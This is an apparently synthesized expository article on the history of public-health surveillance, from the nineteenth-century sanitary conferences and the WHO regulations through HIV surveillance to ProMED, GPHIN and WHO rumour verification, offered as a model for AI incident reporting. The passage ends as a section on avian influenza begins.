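# Public-health surveillance after HIV and SARS as a model for governing AI incidents

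## Disease surveillance and international reporting before AIDS

Public-health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data on harm in a population so that someone can act on it. Governments have practised it across borders since the nineteenth century, when they began to send one another telegrams about cholera. HIV and SARS later changed the practice. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, had been spreading for decades before doctors noticed it, and SARS, a severe respiratory infection, spread between countries through air travel in 2003. Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence have since studied the surveillance systems that followed, because institutions in both fields need to notice new dangers early, even when the people who see them first have reasons to stay silent.

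Doctors are the first to see a disease outbreak, followed by the ministries above them, which know that news of it will frighten off traders and tourists. The companies that build or run AI systems are often the first to see problems with them, and they may also expect a report to lose them customers or bring a lawsuit. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system has led to harm, though the exact definition varies between laws and between incident databases. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

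### The surveillance chain

A disease warning passes through six steps: event, recognition, report, verification, decision and action. For example, a person falls ill with cholera. A clinician or laboratory recognises that the illness matters and reports it to a health authority. The authority verifies the report, perhaps by retesting the samples. An official then decides how to respond, and others carry out the decision by isolating patients or closing a contaminated well.

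Each link in the reporting chain can act only on what the previous link passes on. Suppose that 100 outbreaks begin in a region in one year. Clinicians recognise 80 of them, local officials report half of those, and the national laboratory confirms 90% of the reports, so the minister hears of 36. A perfect laboratory would raise that number to only 40, while full reporting by local officials would raise it to 72. A delay at one link also leaves more work for the next. If cases double every week and a local official holds a report of 10 cases for three weeks, even the fastest response team will start with 80 patients to find.

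Recognition depends on a *case definition*, the written criteria officials use to decide whether to count an event. A ministry that counts every adult with severe watery diarrhoea as a cholera case will find more outbreaks than one that waits for a laboratory to grow the bacterium, but it will also count many people who have something else. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) describes both sides of this trade-off with measures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of true events that a system detects. Positive predictive value is the proportion of reported events that are true, and the rest are *false alarms*. In the example above, 40 of the 100 outbreaks reached the laboratory, so sensitivity at that point in the chain was 40 per cent. If 160 mistaken reports arrived with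 them, four reports in five were false alarms, and the laboratory spent most of its time investigating them.

Health authorities collect information in several ways. In *indicator-based surveillance*, clinics and laboratories send in routine counts of defined cases. These counts can be compared from week to week, but they leave out any disease without a case definition. *Event-based surveillance* can catch such a disease because staff search news, rumours and informal reports for anything unusual and then try to verify it. *Sentinel surveillance* is repeated testing at chosen sites, such as a few clinics, to estimate how common a condition is without waiting for doctors to report cases. It suits infections that people carry for years without feeling ill.

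To interpret a count, analysts also need an *exposure denominator*, the population at risk or the amount of use, which they divide the count by to get a rate. Fifty cases are a disaster in a town of 10,000 people but may be an ordinary month's total in a city of a million.

### The sanitary conferences, 1851–1938

International reporting began as a compromise between trade and the fear of cholera, which came to Europe in repeated epidemics. Each port had its own quarantine rules, and a ship held for weeks lost its owner money even if no one on board was ill. *International health work* (2011) describes early cooperation as an attempt to reconcile the growing movement of goods and people with the growing risk of infection.

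In 1851 diplomats and scientists from the European powers, Turkey and Russia met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference. According to *The past and present of pandemic management* (D'Abramo, 2021), the delegates declared that they would exclude politics from their deliberations, but they failed to do so. According to *Adrien Proust*, an article on a French physician who attended the later meetings, Britain opposed any rule that it thought might hinder its trade. Britain and Austria argued that quarantine was useless against cholera because the disease spread through the general atmosphere. The meetings from 1859 to 1874 achieved little. At Rome in 1885 the German bacteriologist Robert Koch and others maintained that cholera spread through drinking water. The British delegates rejected any suggestion that ships carried cholera from India to Europe, and they blocked "theoretical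 discussions" of its causes.

Sincere medical disagreement may explain part of this, since in 1851 nobody had established that microbes cause disease. That explanation is less plausible for 1885. The British position also mattered outside the negotiations, because a government that denies a disease can travel by ship has no reason to report which of its ports are infected. Commercial interest was already influencing the second link of the chain before any question of reporting arose.

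Governments reached agreement once they saw surveillance as a cheaper substitute for quarantine. At Venice in 1892 they adopted a telegraphic system for following infected or suspected ships through the Suez Canal, and each government could penalise a ship that left its declared course to approach one of that government's ports. At Dresden in 1893 they made weekly telegraphic notification of cholera compulsory. By D'Abramo's account, each notification had to state where and when the outbreak began and the number of cases and deaths. This was recognisably modern indicator-based surveillance, but its purpose was narrow. D'Abramo argues that it protected Europe from the health crises of its own colonies, while colonial governors in India blamed cholera on the habits of the Indian population and so avoided the cost of rebuilding aqueducts and irrigation canals.

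Diseases were added to the international reporting system only after they had caused alarm. *The Third Plague Pandemic in Europe* connects the 1897 Venice conference, which dealt specifically with plague, to an earlier outbreak of more than 400 cases on the Volga and to the deaths of two sailors from Bombay aboard a ship in London in 1896.

Kirchhelle and Podolsky (2022), in *An Awkward Fit*, count fourteen conferences and list conventions of 1892, 1903, 1912 and 1926. These were ordinary treaties, so each state had to ratify each one separately. Richards, in *The Port Health Service*, observed that ratification took years and that governments sometimes withdrew their agreement. As a result, two neighbouring ports could be working under different codes.

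### What the World Health Organization may order

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948 as the United Nations agency for health, could avoid the ratification problem. Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, notes that the WHO's constitution permits its governing body, the World Health Assembly of all member states, to adopt regulations on quarantine and other procedures against the international spread of disease. The old conventions bound only states that ratified them, but these regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a set period. For the WHO's *Additional Regulations amending the International Health Regulations (1969)* (1982), that period was six months.

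The World Health Organization's *Constitution* also gives it technical functions that matter for surveillance, including revising the international names of diseases and standardising diagnostic procedures. Without that work, two countries might count different illnesses as cholera.

Outside the regulations, WHO can only advise. Fidler (2003), in *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*, stresses that a new rule becomes binding only with the Assembly's approval. The Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, may therefore recommend a measure during an outbreak but cannot impose it. WHO cannot close a port or fine a ministry. Under the 1969 rules, it could investigate an outbreak only with the consent of the government concerned.

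### The rules of 1951 and 1969

In May 1951 the Assembly replaced the old conventions with a single code, the World Health Organization's *International Sanitary Regulations*. The 1962 printing covered six diseases: plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. The regulations' stated aim was the greatest possible security against the spread of disease with "the minimum interference with world traffic".

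National health administrations had to telegraph WHO within 24 hours of learning that a local area had become infected. Under the code, an area counted as infected with cholera or smallpox if one person caught the disease from a local patient, or two people caught it from a traveller who had brought it in. For typhus and relapsing fever, only an epidemic counted. Administrations then had to telegraph the source of the disease and the numbers of cases and deaths, at least weekly while an epidemic lasted.

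Governments also had to send WHO a weekly case count for every town next to a port or airport. After an outbreak, they had to report the absence of cases until the area counted as free of infection. WHO passed this information to all other health administrations and also had to tell them which required weekly reports had not arrived. This last duty was useful because a missing report could mean either that there were no cases or that a government had not disclosed them, and the rule at least made the gap visible to other governments.

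Governments that reported outbreaks got protection in exchange, because the code set the maximum measures that any state could impose on international traffic over these diseases. A country that admitted to having cholera could therefore know in advance the most severe restrictions its trading partners could lawfully impose.

The Assembly revised the code in July 1969, removing typhus and relapsing fever and keeping cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. The revised code took effect in January 1971 as the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *International Health Regulations* (1971). Governments now had to report even a single locally acquired case within 24 hours and define the infected area within a further 24 hours. Kirchhelle and Podolsky point out that the Assembly adopted these rules during the Hong Kong influenza pandemic, yet influenza was not among the four diseases and WHO gained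 no significant new powers. In May 1981, after the eradication of smallpox, the Assembly removed it from the list. From 1 January 1982 the binding list consisted of cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the Assembly had added no diseases in thirty years.

The short list was the most obvious weakness. A government that found a cluster of patients with an unknown illness had no duty under the Regulations to tell anyone, however many of them died. (The rules that the Assembly adopted in 2005 replaced the closed list with criteria for judging any unusual event.)

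The 24-hour deadline was also less strict than it sounds. It began only when the national health administration learned of a case, so it did not cover the weeks in which a village clinic failed to recognise the disease or a provincial office failed to pass the news upward. Baker and Fidler note that the 1969 rules contained no strategy for building the capacity to detect disease inside countries.

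The third weakness was dependence on governments. Baker and Fidler, like Fidler in his earlier article, read the 1969 rules as allowing the World Health Organization to use only information that governments supplied, which excluded newspaper reports and letters from missionary hospitals. The reporting government also set the boundary of the infected area, and special measures against arrivals from that area depended on that government's notification. Read strictly, the rules gave a country's ships better legal protection if the country kept quiet than if it reported.

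### Why governments hid outbreaks

A country that reported an outbreak suffered immediately, because other states might refuse its exports and tourists would stay away. Most of the benefit went to people in other countries who avoided infection without knowing that the report had protected them.

As an invented example, suppose that an outbreak will cost a country $100 million in trade and tourism if the world learns of it. Prompt reporting would bring $20 million worth of outside help, so reporting costs the country $80 million overall. If the government hides the outbreak, there is a 50% chance that the news gets out anyway, too late for any help, so hiding costs $50 million on average. A government that considers only its own losses will hide the outbreak, even though prompt reporting would save neighbouring countries $500 million.

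Either of two changes would make reporting cheaper than hiding. If outsiders discovered more than 80 per cent of hidden outbreaks, hiding would cost more on average than the $80 million cost of reporting. If other countries limited their restrictions so that they cost the affected country only $30 million, reporting would cost it $10 million and hiding $15 million.

The rules of 1951 and 1969 relied on states to keep their health measures within a set maximum. Fidler writes that the Regulations failed to stop member states from imposing "excessive and irrational" restrictions on travel and trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, the main treaty on world trade, gave states a separate legal ground for restricting trade to protect health if they met its conditions. A government deciding whether to report cholera therefore had little reason to trust that other states would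 respond moderately. Baker and Fidler conclude that fear of political and economic harm undermined the duty to report.

It is hard to know how often governments hid outbreaks because of that fear, since WHO would have no record of an outbreak that was successfully hidden. Some governments surely failed to report outbreaks because they didn't know about them, in countries where few patients saw a doctor and even fewer had a laboratory test. WHO had no good way to distinguish concealment from ignorance. It could ask the health ministry, but if the ministry denied the outbreak or did not answer, WHO had no right to send anyone to investigate.

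## HIV, 1981–2000: an epidemic found decades after it began

No government knew of the AIDS epidemic when it began, so none concealed its start. The human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) slowly destroys the immune system. In the late stage, called acquired immunodeficiency syndrome (AIDS), patients develop infections and cancers that a healthy body would resist. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, when people had already been passing on the virus for at least sixty years.

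### The drug requests and the first report

In early 1981 Sandra Ford handled doctors' requests for rare medicines at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. One was pentamidine, which the agency stocked for imported cases of sleeping sickness. Doctors also used it against *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that healthy people almost never get. No company had a licence to sell pentamidine in the United States, so every doctor who wanted it had to ask the CDC.

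Ford noticed that requests were rising and that the new patients were adult men (Schultz and Bloch, *In Memoriam*, 2016). One New York doctor asked for a second course because the first had failed, which had never happened before. Two weeks later, another New York doctor told her about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi sarcoma, a rare cancer. Ford had no medical training, but she kept careful records, and she told her supervisor that something unusual was going on.

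The drug service worked as a surveillance system, though nobody had designed it as one, because every request in the country came to the same desk and the staff knew what a normal request looked like. Curran and Jaffe (2011), in *AIDS the Early Years and CDC's Response*, mention an earlier review of the requests, which had found the pneumonia almost only in people with cancer or another known reason for weak immunity. If ordinary pharmacies had sold pentamidine, each pharmacist might have filled one or two odd prescriptions and not followed them up.

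Doctors in Los Angeles were meanwhile treating similar patients. Michael Gottlieb and his colleagues wrote up five cases with the help of a CDC officer stationed at the county health department. They submitted the report in early May, and CDC specialists in parasitic and sexually transmitted diseases checked it before publication, according to *First Report of AIDS* (2001). The agency's weekly bulletin published it on 5 June 1981 as *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (Gottlieb, Schanker, Fan and colleagues, 1981).

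The five patients were gay men aged 29 to 36, treated at three hospitals since October 1980. Two had died. They did not know one another and had no known contacts in common. The immune cells of the three men tested responded very weakly. In an accompanying note, the CDC suggested a link with "some aspect of a homosexual lifestyle or disease acquired through sexual contact". It discussed cytomegalovirus, a common infection all five men had, as a possible cause, but drew no firm conclusion.

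In July the CDC formed a task force, whose first jobs were to write a case definition and look for more patients. James Curran, who coordinated it, recalled in a 1996 note to the original report that other countries soon adopted the definition. By the end of 1982 the pattern of cases suggested an agent that spread through sex and blood. In 1983, 21 months after the first report, US health officials advised people at higher risk not to donate blood or plasma. No laboratory had yet published a description of the virus, but counting patients by age, sex, sexual contacts and transfusions had been enough to work out how to avoid the disease.

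### Sixty years without a report

*Viral Phylodynamics* describes surveillance records from the early period of the epidemic as almost nonexistent, so geneticists have used the virus itself to estimate when the epidemic began. HIV mutates as it spreads, so two samples differ more the longer ago their lineages separated. With samples of known date, researchers can estimate how fast the differences build up and work backwards to when a common ancestor existed. As an invented example, if each lineage changed by 1 per cent every ten years, two samples that differed by 12 per cent would have had a common ancestor about 60 years earlier, since each lineage accounts for half of the difference.

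The two oldest known HIV-1 sequences come from samples that doctors in Kinshasa took in 1959 and 1960. They match at only 88 per cent of positions, as *Next-Generation Sequencing Reveals Continued Circulation of Rare HIV-1 Subtypes* (2026) notes, so the virus must have been circulating long before then. *Newly Discovered Archival Data Show Coincidence of a Peak of Sexually Transmitted Diseases* lists the more recent estimates for the date of the pandemic strain's ancestor. Their central dates run from 1906 to 1920, with margins of error from 1884 to 1930. The virus first passed from a chimpanzee to a person, probably a hunter or butcher in south-eastern Cameroon, at some earlier time. Genetic dating cannot show when, because it dates only the ancestor of the surviving lineages.

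An infected traveller probably brought the virus to Kinshasa in the 1920s. *Elucidation of Early Evolution of HIV-1 Group M in the Congo Basin* dates its arrival in the Americas to 1966 and in East Africa to around 1970. The virus had therefore been in the Americas for about fifteen years when Ford noticed the drug requests.

The delay between infection and illness, about ten years, explains only part of this. It would have hidden the first decade and perhaps made the second hard to interpret, but it would not have hidden the next four. For much of that time there were probably few patients, and they would have died of illnesses such as tuberculosis and chronic diarrhoea, which doctors in Kinshasa saw every day. Doctors recognised the epidemic in Los Angeles, which was thousands of miles from where it began but better equipped to detect it. The city had specialists who knew how rare *Pneumocystis*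 pneumonia was in healthy young men, and laboratories that could confirm it from a lung biopsy.

### Counting infections from AIDS cases

After 1981 health departments could count AIDS patients, but those cases came from infections years earlier. *Estimating the incidence and diagnosed proportion of HIV infections in Japan* explains that AIDS takes about ten years to develop. During most of that time infected people feel well and can infect others. A health minister who saw 100 AIDS cases in 1985 was seeing the results of infections from around 1975. SARS patients fell ill within days, which made their contacts far easier to find in time.

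Statisticians tried to recover the missing infections by a method called *back-calculation*. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* gives its basic equation:

A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ I(s) f(t − s) ds

Here t is the year people fall ill and s is an earlier year when people caught the virus, both measured from the start of the epidemic at time 0. A(t) is the rate of new AIDS cases in year t, and I(s) is the rate of new infections in year s. The *incubation distribution* f(t − s) is the probability density for falling ill t − s years after infection. The integral adds up the cases that come from each past year's infections. If 1,000 people caught the virus eight years ago and 10 per cent of infected people fall ill in their eighth year, that group contributes 100 of this year's cases.

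Health departments knew A from case reports, and studies of people with known infection dates gave estimates of f. Statisticians then looked for the infection curve I that best reproduced the observed cases.

A simplified example shows how large the hidden part of an epidemic can be. Suppose the total number of infections doubles every year and everyone falls ill exactly ten years after infection. Everyone who has fallen ill so far was infected at least ten years ago. The total has doubled ten times since then, so there have been 2¹⁰, or 1,024, infections for every case. A country with 100 AIDS cases would have about 102,000 infections.

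Case counts can also make a successful prevention campaign look like a failure. If all transmission stopped tomorrow, new cases in this example would keep doubling for ten years.

Back-calculation depends heavily on f, the incubation distribution, which nobody knew well. If infections still double every year and the average delay is still ten years, but half of the infected fall ill after five years and the other half after fifteen, cumulative infections are only about 64 times cumulative cases. A hundred cases would then imply 6,400 infections instead of 102,000. In *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation*, Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell found that different incubation distributions fitted the reported US cases equally well but produced very different infection curves. They concluded that the method might be too unreliable to use without other information.

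Recent infections were the hardest to estimate. Very few people develop AIDS within a year of catching the virus, so the case count contains almost no information about the past year's transmission, which officials most need to know when planning a campaign. During the 1990s, drugs that delayed illness also changed f. Fifteen years after the first report, the estimate in Curran's note still ranged from 650,000 to 950,000 Americans living with HIV.

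### The change of definition in 1993

The case count also depended on how officials defined AIDS. The first US definition required a disease from a fixed list, such as *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, in a patient with no other known reason for weak immunity. The CDC lengthened the list in 1985 and 1987, after a blood test for HIV became available.

The list of illnesses that defined AIDS reflected those of the first patients, most of whom were gay men. Women with HIV often developed other conditions and could die without counting as AIDS patients. US officials also used the definition to decide who qualified for disability benefits. ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, campaigned with lawyers and women's groups for a wider definition. Its members also pressed the Food and Drug Administration to let patients have experimental drugs sooner, and some taught themselves enough about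 clinical trials to argue over their design with the scientists who ran them. Patients had rarely had so much influence over how a government studied their disease.

In January 1993 the CDC added invasive cervical cancer, tuberculosis of the lungs and recurrent pneumonia to its list of AIDS-defining illnesses. More importantly, it began counting anyone with HIV as an AIDS case if a microlitre of their blood contained fewer than 200 CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys, even if they felt well.

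Reported cases more than doubled, from about 49,000 in 1992 to over 103,000 in 1993. More than half of the patients reported in 1993 met only the new criteria, and the number who met the old ones barely changed. The new rule added many patients who would have entered the count a year or two later anyway. Reported cases therefore jumped in 1993 and dropped back afterwards, but neither shift was caused by a change in how many people were catching HIV.

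The wider definition was still better for patients and for planning hospital care, but it made counts harder to compare over time. Back-calculation from the new counts also required a new f, because people now met the definition of AIDS sooner after infection. To adjust for the change, CDC statisticians estimated when each newly eligible patient would have met the old criteria, and they published adjusted trends alongside the raw counts.

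### Testing pregnant women

A blood test could detect HIV infection before people fell ill. Testing a whole population was impractical, and volunteers would have been a poor sample because people who suspected they had HIV might be more or less willing than others to come forward. Many countries turned to sentinel surveillance at antenatal clinics.

The usual method was *unlinked anonymous testing*. Clinics already took blood from pregnant women to test for syphilis. Staff removed the name from the leftover blood, kept a few details such as the woman's age and the clinic, and sent the blood for an HIV test. No one could trace a result back to a woman, so the HIV test gave her no reason to avoid the clinic. Each site also had a known exposure denominator, the number of women tested. South Africa's annual survey found HIV in fewer than 1 per cent of pregnant women in 1990 and nearly a quarter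 in 2000, when much of the resulting illness was still years away.

The obvious objection is that the health service detected a woman's infection and did not tell her. This was easier to defend in 1988, when doctors could offer little treatment, than after 1994, when a trial showed that the drug zidovudine greatly reduced transmission from mother to baby. The CDC suspended a similar survey of newborns' blood in 1995, after members of Congress objected that mothers were not learning the results.

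Pregnant women tested at antenatal clinics are an imperfect sample for estimating how many people have HIV. All of them have recently had unprotected sex, which tends to push the estimate up, but HIV reduces fertility, which pushes it down. The surveyed clinics were also often in towns. The errors could be large. In 2007 UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS, cut its estimate for India from 5.7 million infections to about 2.5 million after a household survey and results from many more clinics became available. Antenatal surveys were more reliable for showing whether infection at the same clinics was rising or falling.

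Testing at antenatal clinics could also miss an epidemic entirely. Where HIV spread mainly among people who injected drugs, the rate in pregnant women might stay near zero for years. In 2000 WHO and UNAIDS published guidelines for *second-generation surveillance*, which matched the method to the stage of the epidemic. If more than 1 per cent of pregnant women had HIV, the epidemic was "generalised" and antenatal clinics remained the main source of data. If the rate was lower but more than 5 per cent of some other group had the virus, it was "concentrated", and health ministries were to test that group regularly. If no group had reached 5 per cent, they were to look for early signs among the people most at risk.

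The guidelines also asked countries to survey behaviour, such as condom use and needle-sharing. Survey answers are less reliable than blood tests, because people lie about sex and drugs, but a rise in needle-sharing can warn of infections before they happen.

### Reporting by name

Anonymous surveys measured the epidemic but could not help any particular person. Health departments wanted names so that they could help individuals, and this led to the longest dispute in HIV surveillance. American doctors already reported AIDS patients by name to state or local authorities. CDC's standard form, the *Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS) Case Report*, had a space for the name, but the states kept the names and did not send them to the CDC. The dispute was over whether to also report the names of people who had tested positive but were still well. Colorado began to require this in 1985, and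 other states followed over the next two decades.

Supporters of reporting HIV cases by name pointed to *contact tracing*, a standard practice for syphilis in which health workers ask an infected person about sexual partners and then warn those partners. With names, officials could also remove duplicate reports and check whether patients were receiving care.

Opponents replied that people named on a government list could lose their jobs, homes or health insurance. Gay sex was still a crime in many American states. If fear of the list kept people from taking the test, they would get neither treatment nor advice, and the health department would learn less than before. In 1996 someone leaked a computer disk with the names of about 4,000 people with AIDS to two Florida newspapers.

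A randomised trial in North Carolina (Landis and colleagues, 1992) provides good evidence that contact tracing finds people. When patients agreed to tell their partners themselves, only 7 per cent of the partners were known to have been told, compared with 50 per cent when health department counsellors did it. But a counsellor can ask for partners' names without putting the patient on a permanent state register, so the trial supports active tracing more than it supports the register.

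The evidence on whether recording names deterred people from HIV testing is mixed. When Oregon offered anonymous tests alongside confidential ones, Fehrs and colleagues (1988) found that demand rose by about half overall and more than doubled among gay men, which suggests that many people had been avoiding testing. Nakashima and colleagues (1998) compared testing at public sites in six states before and after the introduction of reporting by name. They found no significant fall in total tests beyond existing trends, though testing among gay men dropped by about 4 per cent in two of the states.

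These results are compatible because most people who take a test don't know the reporting rules, and those who do can choose an anonymous test where one exists. Removing the anonymous option is riskier than adding names to the confidential system. But neither study could count people who never visited a public clinic, the group the opponents were worried about. By 2008 every American state reported HIV by name. The change was easier by then because effective treatment, available from 1996, gave people a strong reason to find out whether they were infected.

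A register's safety also depends on the laws around it. In late 2026 Angeli Achrekar, deputy head of UNAIDS, warned that criminalisation of the groups most affected by HIV was increasing for the first time since the agency began tracking it (allAfrica, *Access Is Key to Ending Aids, UN Warns, in Call to Action*, 2026).

### Border bans and the United Nations programmes

Many governments responded to AIDS as earlier governments had responded to cholera, by trying to keep it out. Dozens of countries restricted the entry or residence of people with HIV, including the United States from 1987 until January 2010.

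The travel bans were unlikely to work. By 1987 the virus had been in the Americas for about two decades, and border officials did not test returning citizens, who could carry it as easily as foreigners. Since infected travellers looked healthy, a ban also gave them a reason to avoid a test or hide the result. The organisers of the 1992 International AIDS Conference moved it from Boston to Amsterdam because of the American ban.

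WHO took the opposite approach. In 1987 it set up what became the Global Programme on AIDS under Jonathan Mann, an American doctor who had led an AIDS research project in Kinshasa. The programme helped governments write national AIDS plans and set up surveillance. Mann argued that discrimination helped spread the epidemic because it drove infected people away from the clinics that could count and help them. His argument gave health ministries a practical reason to protect patients' rights, even if the moral reason did not persuade them.

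Mann resigned in 1990 after a conflict with WHO's Director-General. By then other UN agencies were running their own AIDS projects, and donors wanted a single coordinator. UNAIDS replaced the Global Programme in January 1996, and its estimates became the standard account of the epidemic. Kenneth Ngure of the International AIDS Society told National Herald that "many governments and scientists across Africa use the UNAids data" to decide where to put more effort (*Global alarm as UN proposes shutting UNAids by end of 2026*).

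In October 2026 the UNAIDS board rejected the UN Secretary-General's proposal to close UNAIDS that year and chose a smaller organisation that would keep data among its core functions (Cullinan, 2026, *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*). The same article reports that UNAIDS staff numbers had already fallen from 608 to 294. International funding for all HIV work fell by 18 per cent in 2025, to $7.3 billion (Down To Earth, 2026, *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk*). Clinics were doing fewer tests, and UNAIDS acknowledged that its estimates did not yet capture the full effect of the cuts (The Straits Times, *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress*).

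### An argument for watching for unknown diseases

Before AIDS, many doctors and officials in rich countries thought that antibiotics and vaccines were steadily solving the problem of infectious disease. In 1992 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published *Emerging Infections*, by a committee led by the microbiologist Joshua Lederberg and the virologist Robert Shope. The committee treated AIDS as one of a series of new infections, and argued that more would appear as people travelled more, cleared land and changed how they produced food, and as microbes evolved. It recommended that the United States strengthen its own surveillance and lead in building a global system.

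HIV only partly supports this argument. A network looking for clusters of unusual illness would probably have missed the virus in Kinshasa in the 1930s, when patients were few and hard to tell apart from other sick people. It might have found AIDS in the 1970s, when cases were increasing in several countries. Detecting it a few years earlier would have mattered a great deal. If infections were doubling every year, a warning three years earlier would have come when one-eighth as many people were infected.

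Such a network would also have needed governments to share what their doctors found. The international rules did not require this for AIDS because they covered only three other diseases, according to *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007). The list did not change in the 1990s, although new HIV infections peaked at 3.5 million in 1994, according to UNAIDS estimates in *The Straits Times*.

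## Rumour monitoring and response networks, 1991–2002

Until the 1990s WHO mostly waited for governments to report outbreaks. Its staff then began to look for outbreaks themselves, in newspapers, emails and rumours, and to ask governments about what they found. The International Health Regulations still covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and three outbreaks in five years had convinced many officials that the regulations did not work.

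### Peru, Surat and Kikwit

Cholera reached Peru in January 1991 and spread through parts of Latin America that had reported only scattered cases before. Peru notified WHO of the outbreak, as the rules required. Hundreds of thousands of Peruvians fell ill that year, and the country lost export earnings because other governments restricted imports of its fish and other foods.

India lost heavily in 1994 over a much smaller outbreak. According to *Health Communication during SARS*, eight Indian states reported 5,150 cases of plague and 56 deaths within two months. More than 100,000 people fled Surat, a city of about 2 million. Neighbouring countries closed their borders to travellers and cargo from India, and airlines stopped flights. Heymann and Rodier (2001), in *Hot Spots in a Wired World*, put the losses in trade and tourism at around $2 billion and say exaggerated news coverage contributed.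 Doctors never reached a definitive diagnosis, as *Socio-epidemiological determinants of 2002 plague outbreak in Himachal Pradesh, India* points out, so nobody could say how many of the 5,150 patients had plague. Because plague was a listed disease, the Regulations limited the border measures other countries could take, but governments ignored the limits. Health ministers elsewhere therefore had good reason to keep quiet about plague.

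Ebola began spreading in Kikwit, a city in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), by January 1995, but laboratories did not identify it until May. The virus, which causes a severe fever, killed about 250 people there, most of those it infected. Zaire had no duty to report it because Ebola was not on the Regulations' list of reportable diseases.

That same May, the World Health Assembly asked WHO's Director-General to revise the Regulations, which took ten years. Meanwhile, WHO set up a rapid-response unit, announced in *WHO Establishes New Rapid-Response Unit for Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Stroot, 1996), to help contain outbreaks like the one in Zaire. Other new tools also needed no treaty, and the first came from outside WHO.

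### ProMED

In 1993 several scientists who had worked on the Institute of Medicine's *Emerging Infections* helped found the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED). Stephen Morse, its first chair, writes in the Institute of Medicine's *Surveillance Networks* (2007) that the founders wanted a worldwide network of laboratories, preferably under WHO. By his account, WHO's Director-General at the time did not think infectious disease surveillance was one of the organisation's core responsibilities.

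ProMED's email list began as a way for its committee to keep in touch. At a meeting in June 1994 the members realised that they had no common means of communication. A Ghanaian colleague had a telex but no fax machine, and the Russians had fax machines but no money for paper. The non-profit SatelLife connected the remote members by satellite radio. Once they were all using email, Morse and his colleagues saw that the list could also carry outbreak reports from anyone.

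Clinicians, laboratory staff, missionaries and journalists send reports. An editor passes each one to a moderator with expertise in the subject, who judges whether it is scientifically plausible, adds comments and posts it. A moderator who is unsure can post it as a request for information, and subscribers who live nearby may reply with what they know. By 2007, about 100 emails a day led to seven to ten posts, which went to some 40,000 subscribers.

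A medical missionary with a radio email link sent ProMED one of the earliest reports of Ebola in Kikwit. The email list also carried an early report of an outbreak in Venezuela of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a viral brain infection. The government denied the outbreak, and the health minister resigned after tests confirmed it.

Morse writes that more than 95 per cent of the information on ProMED's open list proved reliable, but this figure comes from ProMED's own editor. Some people had feared that an open list would leave health officials investigating false rumours.

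### GPHIN

ProMED relied on reports that people sent in. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which the government and WHO developed as a prototype in 1997, searched published news instead. By 2000 it was monitoring about 600 sources.

Keller, Blench and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, describe how a later version sorted the news. Every 15 minutes, software collected articles that matched search terms. It assigned each article to a category, such as human disease or chemical accident, and scored its relevance. Articles with high scores went straight into a database. Analysts read those with lower scores and decided whether to publish them, dismiss them or send subscribers an alert. The system handled about 4,000 articles a day.

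The analysts were essential because software of that period was poor at judging context. It could select an article about "election fever" because of the word *fever*, and miss a report of unexplained deaths in a village because the text didn't include the name of a disease. Analysts also checked the rejected articles for missed outbreaks and updated the search terms.

WHO verified 578 outbreaks in 132 countries between July 1998 and August 2001. Heymann and Rodier report that Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) was the first to pick up 56 per cent of them. GPHIN also picked up an early signal of SARS in November 2002. Canada let the system decline in the years before COVID-19.

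The 56 per cent is impressive for a prototype, but GPHIN then searched only English and French sources. If only Chinese or Arabic newspapers covered an outbreak, the system would miss it until someone wrote about it in English or French. The figure also does not measure GPHIN's sensitivity, because the 578 outbreaks include only those WHO found out about.

### From rumour to confirmed outbreak

WHO needed a way to check these reports before acting on them, so in early 1997 it set up an outbreak verification team. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes the team's procedure.

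Suppose a newspaper reports that 30 people in a border town have died of a fever. The team first asks whether the event could matter internationally, because the illness is unusually severe or deadly, because it might cross a border or disrupt travel and trade, or because the country is likely to need help. The team also looks at the area's history. If malaria kills 30 people in that town every rainy season, the reported deaths may be normal.

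If the event still looks important, the team emails the WHO regional office, which asks the country's health authorities for details, usually through WHO's representative there. The team may also ask the Red Cross or the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. When the answers come back, the team decides whether the event is an outbreak, meaning more cases than it would expect for that population and period. It also checks the event against the international criteria again.

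WHO then shared the results in a confidential weekly list sent to about 800 health officials, aid workers and others. The list included rumours that the team was still checking, while the public *Disease Outbreak News* carried only officially confirmed outbreaks. Critics complained that this kept the public waiting, and Grein and colleagues replied that the delay prevented WHO from publishing mistakes.

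In its first two years of records, from July 1997, the team listed 246 outbreaks. Unofficial sources supplied the first report of 71 per cent of these, and were the most common first source even for the three diseases that governments were legally required to report. The team failed to substantiate only two of the 246. It also looked into 69 other events that it left off the list, mostly because they did not meet the criteria. Four of these were unfounded, and the team could not resolve another seven.

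Most of the delay came before WHO received any report. For outbreaks with a known start date, the median time to the first report was 18 days, and for acute respiratory illness it was more than 50. After the first report, the median time to appear on the weekly list was only three days. Unofficial reports arrived about as late as official ones. The new system had therefore improved reporting and verification much more than recognition, since journalists can report an outbreak only after someone has noticed it.

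The procedure still depended on the government's answer, because WHO would not publicly announce an outbreak without official confirmation. *Evaluation of the EpiCore outbreak verification system* (Lorthe, Pollack and colleagues, 2018) describes a later project that asks volunteer health professionals in the area instead of the government.

### Forty rumours about avian influenza

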